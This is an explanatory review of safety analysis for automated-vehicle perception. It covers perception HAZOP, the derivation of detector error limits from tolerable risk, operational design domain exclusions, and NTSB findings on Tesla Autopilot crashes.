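Adding lidar helps a great deal against glare, although the result partly reflects how often the overexposed area was bright sky, where lidar has nothing to measure. It helps much less in spray. On wet motorways, spray from other cars left gaps in the lidar data where the road and vehicles should have been. Multiplying the two sensors' separate failure rates would badly underestimate the chance that both fail together in these conditions.

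These percentages describe images that the camera captured poorly, so they are not failure rates for ordinary driving. A2D2 contains only well-lit daytime scenes, so the underexposed images show dark objects, and the results don't apply to night driving.

The researchers also measured some hazards in a laboratory. The manual for their lidar gave a minimum working distance of 1 m, but they found significant errors at distances up to 2.2 m. One hazard on their list is that the lidar misses a nearby object because someone has ignored the minimum distance. A developer who followed the manual could make that mistake without knowing it.

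### A perception HAZOP for lane keeping

CV-HAZOP concerns what makes an image difficult. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) instead applies guide words to the perception system's output, which affects the car's behaviour more directly. Molloy and McDermid assume that the developer has already identified hazards for the whole vehicle, and they look for perception errors that could cause them. They consider STPA useful for the whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for perception, because a perception system mainly passes information along.

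They adapted the standard guide words to perception. "No" means the system misses something relevant, "as well as" means it reports something that isn't there, and "other than" means it assigns the wrong class. They added "intermittent" for an object the system finds, loses and finds again, or whose class keeps changing, as happened in Tempe.

Their main example is an automated lane-keeping system. These rows come from the part that uses a camera to keep the car in the centre of its lane:

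| What the system reports | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | It includes ground beside the road | The car drives onto a verge, cycle lane or pavement |
| Lane markings | Other than | It takes other markings for lane markings | The car follows them into a bus lane or onto the hard shoulder |
| Curvature of the lane ahead | Less | It reports a bend as gentler than it is | The car enters too fast and crosses into oncoming traffic |

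The analysis should end in safety requirements, but Molloy and McDermid leave these out of their tables and discuss only a few in the text. If a forward-facing sensor reports a negative distance to the car ahead ("reverse"), the software must reject the value as impossible. If the collision warning receives no usable data ("no"), the sensors must detect their own failures or the software must compare one sensor with another. For a reported speed of the car ahead that is too high ("more"), they require the measurement to stay within some margin of error but give no figure for it.

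The row on curvature shows how a team could calculate such a figure. On a bend, a car's sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is its speed and *r* is the bend's radius. Molloy and McDermid cite a limit of 3 m/s² in normal operation, from UN Regulation No. 79. Suppose the true radius is 200 m but the system reports 300 m. The car could then take the bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h), because 30²/300 is 3. Its real sideways acceleration would be 30²/200, or 4.5 m/s², 50% over the limit.

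If the car aims for the limit of 3 m/s², overestimating the radius by some percentage makes it exceed the limit by the same percentage. If the developer made it aim for 2.7 m/s² instead, the system could overestimate the radius by up to 11% before the car exceeded the limit, which turns "less curvature" into a testable requirement.

Molloy and McDermid argue that faults like these still reach vehicles on the road, even though some may look too obvious to need a formal method. They also mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. This is a fair reason to check for obvious faults, but it does not show that the method finds less obvious ones. When they published, they were only beginning to apply the method to a small delivery robot to get feedback.

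### How much depends on the analysts

Zendel and colleagues present their list as a way to ensure that a test dataset is complete, but a dataset can contain every hazard on the list and still lack those they did not think of. They acknowledge this indirectly by saying that the list is not final and they will update it with lessons from tests and from systems in use.

Experts can also get the consequences wrong. A car that overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead will brake too late, because it has less room than its software calculates, and one that underestimates the distance will brake too early. Molloy and McDermid's table for emergency braking has these consequences reversed, though their table for cruise control has them right. A team that worked from the braking table would mistake overestimation, the dangerous error, for one that only annoys the driver.

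The usual remedy is to have several people do the same analysis, and in CV-HAZOP at least three of its authors covered each part of the route. Their separate lists could have shown roughly how much they missed. Suppose one analyst finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards, which suggests that the second has found about half of all the hazards. The total would then be about 100, of which the two have found 80. The estimated total is too low if both analysts tend to miss the same hazards, as people with similar training often do. Zendel and colleagues published the merged list but not the overlap, so readers can't make this rough estimate.

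Few studies in this literature compare methods directly. Graubohm and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment by Törner and others on an electronic steering lock, in which applying general types of failure to the whole system was more efficient than applying low-level hazards to each component. However, a steering lock is far simpler than a perception system, and a more efficient method does not necessarily miss fewer hazards.

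### Language models as analysts

Language models could act as cheap additional analysts. The largest trial so far appears to be *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases involved a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability.

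The models were good at naming the people at risk, and several scored above 0.97 out of 1. They were much worse at explaining how the event would unfold in the given situation, and none scored above 0.2 on this. The researchers conclude that the models often write plausible descriptions of hazards, but judging by these scores, the descriptions frequently differed from the experts' account of what would happen.

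The ratings were also poor. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common ASILs equal weight, the best model scored 0.261. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated as quality management from 14.9% to 41.0%. A developer who accepted those ratings would drop the ASIL requirements for hazards that need them.

By comparison, two safety engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time. That figure probably makes human analysts look more consistent than they are, because the engineers were reviewing existing work rather than producing their own. The trial also supplied the malfunction and the driving situation in every case, so it doesn't show whether a model or a person would think of a perception failure that nobody had listed.

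*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier trial, has a similar gap. It used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an emergency brake and compared the result with a published analysis by human experts. The experts had left out the last two steps, including the step for finding out why an unsafe action occurs, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT can trace a missing brake command back to perception.

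For now, a language model seems more useful for suggesting additional hazards than for deciding which ones a team can ignore. An expert can reject a poor suggestion in a few minutes, but if the model rates a hazard too low, the team can lose a safety requirement.

### Lists that grow too long to test

A more thorough analysis produces a longer list of hazards, which eventually becomes too long to test in full. The CV-HAZOP paper argues that its list reduces the work, because a developer can choose the right 100 km of driving instead of covering a million. This works if each hazard needs only a few test cases. But a detector may cope with spray and with low sun separately and fail when they occur together. The 289 stereo hazards form 41,616 possible pairs, and the German accidents that Babisch and colleagues studied had about six factors each.

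Molloy and McDermid suggest sharing hazard analysis across the industry, as aircraft makers do. The hazards of standard aircraft functions are well known, so engineers start from an existing list and add whatever is new about their design. The Airbus A380, for example, has steerable landing gear, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Carmakers could do the same for common functions such as lane keeping. This would save a lot of repeated effort, but any hazard missing from the shared list would also be missing from the starting point of everyone who uses it.

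Graubohm and colleagues (2020) analyse only a few important scenarios in the early stages, so that the team can set initial safety goals while the design is still easy to change. They leave the exhaustive search for later, which is sensible as long as that search takes place.

### Patterns that only the model reacts to

Guide words have a more basic limitation for learned systems. "As well as" prompts an analyst to ask what would happen if the detector reported something that isn't there, but it does not reveal what would make the detector do so. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. An analyst could easily have written "reports a traffic light that does not exist", but the guide word would not have helped them think of the moon as a cause.

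The examples all come from malfunctions that people had already seen, and the guide words were chosen partly by studying reports of such malfunctions. The examples therefore show that the guide words can classify known failures, which is much easier than predicting new ones. A network can also respond to a combination of pixels that means nothing to a person and may not have a name, so no expert will list it.

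Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, also warn that the standard guide words may miss deviations specific to machine learning. They therefore apply HAZOP to the development process as well as to the finished system. "Less" can then mean too little training data, and "part of" can mean an incomplete definition. In their example, an underwater robot uses a camera to find its dock, and they trace poor detection to labelling mistakes and missing data. A team can correct these without knowing which images the network would get wrong, but it still won't know whether the corrected data contain some other misleading pattern.

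A team can also write a requirement that does not depend on the cause of the error, such as that the car never slow down for a traffic light unless the map shows one there. This would cover the moon, an orange balloon and anything else the network misclassifies as a traffic light. But the car would then ignore temporary lights at roadworks, so the requirement replaces one hazard with another. To choose between the two hazards, the team needs to know how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

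## How does a tolerable risk become an error rate for the model?

A team can use hazard analysis to establish that missing a pedestrian is dangerous, but its specification also needs a limit on how often the detector may miss one. Safety documents often give a limit for the whole car and a score for the detector without connecting them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) cite a safety case template with two sample claims, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

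Salay and colleagues make the connection by splitting the crash rate into three factors. In outline:

crash rate = rate at which a situation arises × chance of a dangerous miss in that situation × chance that the miss causes a crash

A developer can calculate the tolerable miss rate from the tolerable crash rate, how often the car meets the hazard, and the share of dangerous misses that end in a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a crossing pedestrian ten times an hour, that half of all dangerous misses end in a crash, and that one such crash in 10 million hours is tolerable. The detector may then dangerously miss at most one pedestrian in 50 million. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding defensible figures for the calculation.

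### Where the tolerable risk comes from

The EU requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to define acceptance criteria, which state how much risk may remain. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain that existing car standards are little help with this, because ISO 26262 prescribes measures for each safety level but does not specify what accident rate should result. This hardly mattered for driver assistance, where the driver could overrule the system and the driver's own ability served as the reference, but an automated car has no such driver.

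The usual substitute is a comparison with human driving. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that automated driving should cause less harm than human driving, a criterion called a positive risk balance. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated the human accident rate on German motorways, which had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km of driving in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours. The researchers, who worked for Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver.

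A human baseline depends heavily on whose driving it includes. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) expect the real target to be outperforming good drivers. They also point out that accident statistics may include crashes that even a perfect automated car could not have avoided. Comparing these statistics with a model that covers only the car's own failures will make the car look safer than it is.

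Aviation authorities start from the severity of the effect instead. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that official guidance permits lower probabilities for more severe effects. A minor effect, such as slightly reduced safety margins or slightly more work for the crew, may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) per flight hour. The developer therefore doesn't need to find out how often pilots make the same mistake. But the permitted probability depends on the severity rating, which can depend on what the people on board are expected to do.

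### From a minor effect to one missed sign in 5,000

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the aviation method to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs. The system could also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning. The derivation takes three steps:

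1. **Rate the effect.** The pilots are still responsible for spotting signs, and the warning is there in case they are distracted. Losing it is therefore a minor effect, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **Divide the limit among the causes.** A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could produce it. Pai takes over a fault tree from an earlier study, which allows the learned component a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of missing a sign. With an average flight of four hours, the limit from the first step comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, so missed signs receive a tenth of it.
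3. **Divide by the number of encounters.** An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

Pai describes the final figure as "per flight" or "per taxi operation", but after the division by two it can only apply to a single sign. Reading it as a limit per flight would make the requirement twice as strict as intended.

Each step in the derivation depends on the one before it, so the final limit depends on the assumption that the pilots will stop the aircraft. If the aircraft relied on the system instead, missing a sign would have a more severe effect and the network's error limit would be much lower. But Pai's limit has a stated derivation, unlike SMIRK's borrowed thresholds, so a critic can dispute a particular step.

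### Combining twelve images

The system can use more than one image to detect each sign. It must detect a sign from 85 m away while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s). If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 m to stop. That leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system examines a window of 12 images, which would require about ten images a second to fit into that time.

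In each image the network either finds the sign (a hit) or does not (a miss). Simple software then counts the hits and confirms the sign if there are enough of them, in any order. If the images are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability of confirming a sign that is there:

P(confirmed) = Σ C(n, i) × hⁱ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of hits required, and h is the chance of a hit in one image. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. Pai sets n at 12 and k at 6, so seven misses are enough to lose the sign. (Two later versions of the formula in the paper have a misprinted exponent, n − 1.)

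Pai finds that the network just meets the limit when it misses about 12.4% of images, and requires it to miss no more than 10%. The other rows below are additional calculations using the same formula.

| Images missed | Probability of missing the sign | Roughly | Limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2 million | Met |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 20,000 | Met |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 5,000 | Just reached |
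| 15% | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,500 | Exceeded |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 260 | Exceeded |

A system can thus miss only one sign in 20,000 even if its network misses the sign in one image in ten. But if the network's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, the system misses 13 times as many signs, so a developer needs to know the network's miss rate fairly precisely.

The allowable miss rate depends on how many hits are needed to confirm a sign. If one hit were enough, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit, but a single false detection would also trigger a warning. If the network falsely detected a sign in 1% of images, independently each time, it would raise a false alarm in 11% of windows. Pai's calculation covers only missed signs and assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign. He acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements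 too optimistic.

The permitted miss rate also depends on the choice of formula. Pai reports that the earlier study of this system used a different probability distribution, with little justification, and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 19% with five hits required. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, twice the limit.

### When misses come together

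All of this assumes that misses in successive images are independent. But successive images of a sign are nearly identical, and a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. If mud covering half the sign causes a miss, the mud will still be there a tenth of a second later, and the network will probably miss the sign again.

In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A 10% miss rate per image then means the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most 0.02% of images.

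Real misses will fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a few signs that the network always misses would put the system over its limit. If one sign in 1,000 were so faded that the network never found it, those signs alone would put the system at five times its limit, although they would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the share of images missed.

Salay and colleagues suggest that teams choose a formula based on what causes the misses. In their example, a car waiting to turn left has to judge the position of an oncoming vehicle. They consider it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, since the drops and flakes differ from one image to the next. But if the oncoming vehicle has a surface that reflects badly, the error will recur in every image. The distinction is useful, but assuming independence seems optimistic even for rain, because a downpour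 lasts much longer than the second or so in which the car has to decide.

Pai agrees that the images are not independent, but defends the assumption because he uses it only to define the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic sequences whose images do depend on one another. This defence works for the limit of one missed sign in 5,000, because a team can run the system on many approaches to signs and count the misses. It doesn't work for the 10% limit on images, because a network could meet that limit comfortably and still miss far too many signs. The 10% limit is therefore better understood as a design target, with the limit per sign as the safety requirement.

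Pai also calculates that a team would need at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the image miss rate closely enough, but notes that this bound is pessimistic and other methods may need fewer. Twelve images of one sign are not 12 independent samples, so a team that films 2,200 approaches has far fewer independent samples than images.

The assumption also makes the model's requirement surprisingly insensitive to the safety limit. If a developer made the limit 100 times stricter, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 6%. Most of the apparent safety comes from multiplying the miss probabilities together, the step in the calculation with the weakest support.

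### A failure interval for motorway driving

Oboril and colleagues use the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. Their model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the share of time in which an error would lead to a collision. For example, a car that overlooks the vehicle ahead may hit it if that vehicle is braking, but not if it is pulling away.

To estimate that share, they used 150 hours of traffic on German motorways that other researchers had filmed from drones. They treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the car would reach it within 5 seconds.

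| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighted by driving time, the average is 19.9%, so about one in five severe misses (those that could cause serious or fatal injuries) would lead to a collision. To have no more than one such collision in 100,000 hours, roughly the human level, a car could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses an hour, or one in 20,000 hours. For a car ten times better, the limit would be one in 200,000 hours.

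The paper gives three different figures for this result: 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour in its table, 10⁻⁴ with no unit in the text, and 10⁻⁵ an hour in the conclusion. It also gives the weighted average as 0.176 in one place, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. The table is consistent with the data.

The model also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. That is doubtful in heavy spray, which is thickest close behind another vehicle, where a miss matters most. Double counting is another risk. In their trial, Oboril and colleagues judged whether a miss was severe by assuming the worst case, that the vehicle ahead was standing still, so it made sense to reduce the figure afterwards. A team that used the vehicles' real speeds to identify severe misses would already have excluded most of the harmless ones, and reducing the figure again would make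 the car look up to five times safer than it is.

In that trial they ran a lidar detector from academic research on 1.4 hours of public driving data. It made three severe misses, which lasted for 17 images in total. They counted each image as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (printed in the paper as "per second" by mistake). The predicted time between severe collisions was about 25 minutes. This mostly shows how far a single detector is from the target, and a real car would combine several sensors. The data did not come from motorways, because no large enough public motorway dataset existed.

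At the trial's rate of five images a second, one severe miss in 20,000 hours is about three in a billion images, whereas Pai allows a network to miss one image in ten. Some of the difference is real, since Pai's system only backs up a pilot and Oboril and colleagues count only the misses that could injure someone severely. Much of it comes from how the two treat time. Pai's system can miss a sign in six images out of 12 and still confirm it, while the motorway model treats every missed image as a new chance of a collision. Counting the three misses as three events would have given 2.1 errors an hour instead of 12.1, so a specification that sets an error rate also needs to define what counts as one error.

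Oboril and colleagues recognised this problem, and two of them helped to address it in a later model by Popov and colleagues. That model represents a car moving between fast and slow driving, and between intersections and the open road. When a hazard appears, the car may overlook it, on average for 0.8 seconds in fast driving on the open road and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at intersections. Once the car detects the hazard, it may or may not avoid an accident.

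In fast driving, the same chance of overlooking a hazard led to more serious accidents on the open road than at intersections, while in slow driving the reverse was true. The researchers conclude that a developer should improve perception first for fast driving on the open road. A single error rate for the whole ODD would be needlessly strict in some places or too lax in others.

Popov and colleagues' ranking does not apply to pedestrians. They treat accidents below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor because they consider only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, but a car travelling at 50 km/h can easily kill someone on foot. Their accident probabilities also depend on how often a late detection ends in a crash, which they say may be impossible to measure accurately. They vary this figure to see how much it affects their results, so the results are more useful for comparing situations than for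 setting a limit.

### One death in six years at Berlin's crosswalks

Salem and colleagues use accident data to set an accepted risk for a single type of place. They imagine a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, running 22 hours a day, and ask how often the vans may kill a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They require only that the vans do better than human drivers.

Between 2006 and 2011, Berlin recorded one fatal pedestrian accident at a crosswalk. The researchers estimate that people in the city drive for 359 million hours a year, which gives an accepted risk of 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. For the vans, they assume three near misses per van each year and one death for every 3,000 near misses. The fleet would then cause one death a year, in about 8 million hours of driving, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is about 270 times the accepted risk.

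The paper misprints the annual distance driven in Berlin as 8.623 million km, which would take only 359,000 hours to drive at 24 km/h. Its result fits a distance of 8.6 billion km, which is also far more plausible for a city of that size. With the printed distance, the accepted risk would be 1,000 times higher and the imaginary fleet would pass, reversing the conclusion.

The accepted risk is also calculated from only one death. A second death in those six years would have doubled it, and no deaths would have made it zero. By a standard statistical estimate, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the calculated figure to more than five times that figure. The vans would fail the criterion even at the upper end, but nobody could say whether they needed to be 50 times or several thousand times safer. Limiting the criterion to one kind of place makes it more relevant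 to the hazard but excludes most of the data.

Salem and colleagues chose their figures to illustrate a method, and they stop before the step that a perception developer needs. Their remedy is a requirement to detect "reliably" that a pedestrian intends to cross, with no number attached. To supply one, a developer would have to know how often a van meets a crossing pedestrian and how often a miss is fatal. If a van met two an hour and one miss in ten were fatal, the accepted risk would allow about two misses in a billion encounters. (Both of these inputs are invented, and the result assumes that perception may use up the entire accepted risk.)

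### Averages that hide failures

A system can meet a limit on the average while being very good most of the time and nearly useless in some condition. Suppose the network in Pai's example has trouble when the sun is low, which affects 5% of signs. The figures below are invented, apart from the limits. Images are assumed to be independent within each condition.

| Condition | Share of signs | Images missed | Signs missed |
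|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 95% | 8% | 0.001% |
| Low sun | 5% | 40% | 16% |
| Average | | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Limit | | 10% | 0.02% |

The network meets the limit on images, but the system misses 40 times as many signs as it is allowed to. Nearly all of those misses happen in low sun. The system would miss about one sign in six for a pilot who lands every evening, though a pilot who usually lands at midday might never notice the problem.

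The average also changes with the conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of rain or low light from sources such as weather records, and warn that these frequencies vary from place to place. The same detector could therefore meet its limit in a dry city and exceed it in a wet one.

An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people in the same way. Suppose that a detector misses 0.5% of people on foot and 30% of people in wheelchairs, who make up one in 200 of the people it encounters. Its average miss rate is 0.65%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%, but it is 60 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as someone on foot. SMIRK's tests showed a milder form of this problem. The average was acceptable, but the system missed a construction worker more often than its limit allowed.

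Training can make the problem worse. If the developer in this example eliminated every missed detection of a wheelchair user, the average would improve by only 0.15 percentage points, whereas halving the misses among people on foot would improve it by 0.25. A team that judged its progress by the average would therefore have reason to leave wheelchair users until last.

Salay and colleagues set a separate miss rate for each condition that affects perception, such as rain or reflective surfaces. They start with a risk budget for crashes caused by perception errors, divide it among dangerous situations, and then divide each situation's share among the conditions, which they suggest choosing with a hazard analysis such as CV-HAZOP. The result is a measurable limit, for example on how often the detector misses a vehicle within 20 m in rain while the car is waiting to turn left. Only misses that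 could cause a crash count towards the limit.

This is much more informative than a single score because the developer can see which conditions use up most of the budget. But the budget is a total in which each condition counts in proportion to how common it is, so a very high miss rate for a rare group uses up very little of it. To protect that group, the specification needs a separate maximum miss rate for it, however rarely the detector encounters its members.

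*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) argues that requirements on perception should set different limits for different scenarios. It lists features that a specification of a pedestrian should cover, including pose, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. A developer could set a maximum miss rate for each of these, but would need enough test images of every group and condition to check it. If a detector cannot stay within the maximum in some condition, such as low sun, the developer's remaining option is to state that the car must not drive in that condition.

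## Which uses and conditions are excluded, and who has to respect the exclusion?

A developer whose detector misses too many people in low sun can exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD), but a person or a system then has to recognise when the sun is low.

### Four reasons for an exclusion

Developers have four main reasons to exclude a condition, and each needs different evidence.

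| Reason | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is too severe | An estimate of the risk in that condition, above a stated limit | Speeds at which one late detection would probably kill |
| The model performs badly | Test results from that condition that fall short of a requirement | Braking for pedestrians in the dark |
| There are no data to judge | A count of the training and test examples, showing too few | Lorries seen from the side |
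| Another system covers the case | Proof that the other system works in that condition | A driver who watches for cross traffic |

Cho's MIT thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020), defines the ODD as the conditions in which a failure of the automation carries an acceptable risk. A developer could therefore exclude a condition in which the model seldom fails if those failures would be deadly.

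Mobility Engineering Technology's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* argues that when a function fails in a condition it was meant to handle, the developer must either remove that condition from the ODD or improve the function and test it again. Its example is emergency braking for pedestrians, which often failed in the dark when US organisations tested it. Carmakers could improve the sensors or sell the feature as "Daytime" braking. The writers worked for Velodyne, a lidar manufacturer, and recommend lidar as the improvement, but developers face the same choice whether or not they use lidar.

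A lack of data is the weakest of the four reasons for excluding a condition, because the system might work well in that condition or fail completely. It justifies the exclusion only until somebody collects the data. SMIRK's developers chose its exclusions so that they could finish the safety case, which is not one of the four reasons.

Developers often have several reasons for excluding a condition. Until at least the 2016 model year, carmakers did not design emergency brakes to stop for a vehicle crossing the road ahead. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the US road safety regulator, explains why. In an earlier research project, the systems had detected crossing vehicles very late or not at all, and making them more sensitive could have caused more ghost braking. The project also suggested that other safety technologies might handle cross traffic better. In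 Tesla's cars, the image-processing chip relied on a large set of pictures of the backs of vehicles, so it would not recognise the side of a trailer as a target.

These are sensible reasons not to promise braking for cross traffic, but the last one helps only if the car has such a technology. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, was not designed for cross traffic either, so the driver was the only protection left. A developer who excludes a case because another system covers it should check that the other system's specification does not exclude it too.

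### Writing an exclusion that somebody can check

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds an ODD from statements with three parts: an attribute, a relation and a value. His example is a system for motorways without pedestrians at up to 60 km/h:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its ODD only when all three statements are true. Writing the conditions as a formula exposes small disagreements with the original wording. "Up to 60 km/h" would normally include 60, but the formula excludes it, so a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h is outside the ODD even though it fits the written description.

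Published taxonomies such as BSI PAS 1883, from the British standards body, and ISO 34503 can supply the attributes. Both standards group them into scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Both call this an operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy, but Shakeri points out that it describes the surroundings any vehicle might meet, not the part that a particular system can handle. A developer can use either standard as a checklist of attributes, but still has to choose and justify each limit.

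If a specification leaves out an attribute such as road type, it can be read as allowing the system to operate on every type of road. Shakeri calls this the permissive assumption. AVSC (2020), from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium of carmakers and technology companies, describes a driverless service in central Detroit with one list of conditions inside the ODD and another of conditions outside it. Light rain is inside, while mist and the densest fog, with visibility below 61 m, are outside. Heavy rain and fog with visibility between 61 and about 800 m are on neither list. Under the permissive assumption, the service could operate in both, which presumably nobody intended. A rule that excludes every unlisted condition would prevent this.

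AVSC also says that a driverless system must be able to identify or infer its own limits, and that each limit should allow for measurement error. However, it accepts labels such as "moderate rain" (0.26 to 0.76 cm an hour) from developers whose cars do not measure rainfall. Such a label is reasonable in a public description, where it indicates roughly how much rain the sensors can cope with, but the engineering specification must also include the quantity that the car does measure, such as how much of the camera's view is blocked.

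The vague wordings below resemble those in car manuals, and the figures in the testable versions are illustrative.

| Vague wording | Testable wording | What detects that the limit is passed |
|---|---|---|
| Highways and limited-access roads | Only road sections on an approved map, none with a junction or driveway | Satellite position compared with the map |
| Not in poor visibility | Visibility of at least 250 m | An estimate from the cameras, or a weather service |
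| Not on sharp curves | Bends with a radius of at least 300 m | The map |
| Daylight only | Sun at or above the horizon | Clock and position |

The first row comes almost word for word from Tesla's manual, which said the steering function was for "highways and limited-access roads". In 2019 a driver died while using it on US Highway 441 in Florida, which had 34 junctions and private driveways in five miles. The road is a highway in the ordinary American sense, so a driver could have believed he was following that sentence. However, other conditions in the manual ruled out cross traffic.

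AVSC recommends defining the ODD by mapped routes because authorities apply road classes inconsistently. The map then has to stay current, since a long-term work zone can change a route that the developer has already approved.

### Why a warning does not end foreseeable misuse

A developer can decide that a system is not for a particular use and still predict that people will use it that way. That use is then both excluded and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a driver may turn on a motorway feature on a country road, even though the developer did not design it for country roads.

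ISO 21448 requires developers to consider such misuse. Its 2019 version, quoted in the Velodyne paper, gives the example of an inattentive driver using "level 2" automation. At this level, defined by the engineering body SAE, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

US law is similar. NHTSA, citing a 1975 court decision, says that an unreasonable risk from foreseeable abuse by owners can count as a safety defect. It also says that drivers are responsible for reading the manual but often do not, so manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers.

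Even a driver who has read the manual can leave the ODD by mistake. Cho studied accidents and research on human cognition and identified three ways this happens. The driver may be unable to observe that a condition has changed, may fail to observe it, or may not know that it matters. A warning in a manual mainly helps with the last.

A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be for a driver to tell whether an excluded condition is present. A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a barrier while the sun was shining towards its camera. The driver was probably also distracted by a game on his phone. The NTSB found that the sunlight would have caused a person no more than discomfort and that the lane lines, although worn, were readily visible. It could not determine how the light had affected the camera. Drivers who are told not to use the system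 when bright light interferes with the camera have to judge something they cannot see.

### Two crashes on roads outside the stated conditions

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph (119 km/h). Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. The road had junctions and driveways, so it was outside the conditions the manual gave for using Autopilot. Earlier in the trip, the driver had also used Autopilot on a road with no central divider.

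The lorry had been visible for at least seven seconds. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against.

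Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a lorry pulled out of a farm driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h). The Tesla's driver had turned on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Again, neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* found that the environment was clearly outside the ODD and similar to the one at Williston.

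Tesla's main safeguard was a warning to hold the wheel. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds with hands off the wheel, when the car would have travelled more than 770 m. European rules require a warning within 15 seconds, but that would also have been too late in Delray Beach. A warning about the driver's hands is a poor way to enforce a limit on road type, because the driver can meet a hazard on an unsuitable road before the warning comes.

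Tesla could have programmed Autopilot not to turn on on either road. According to the NTSB, the system already used satellite position, road data and speed signs to identify the type of road. After Williston, Tesla used the road type to change the timing of its warnings but still let drivers turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were adequate. Blocking Autopilot might not have prevented the crashes, since both lorry drivers failed to give way, but the Tesla drivers would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road.

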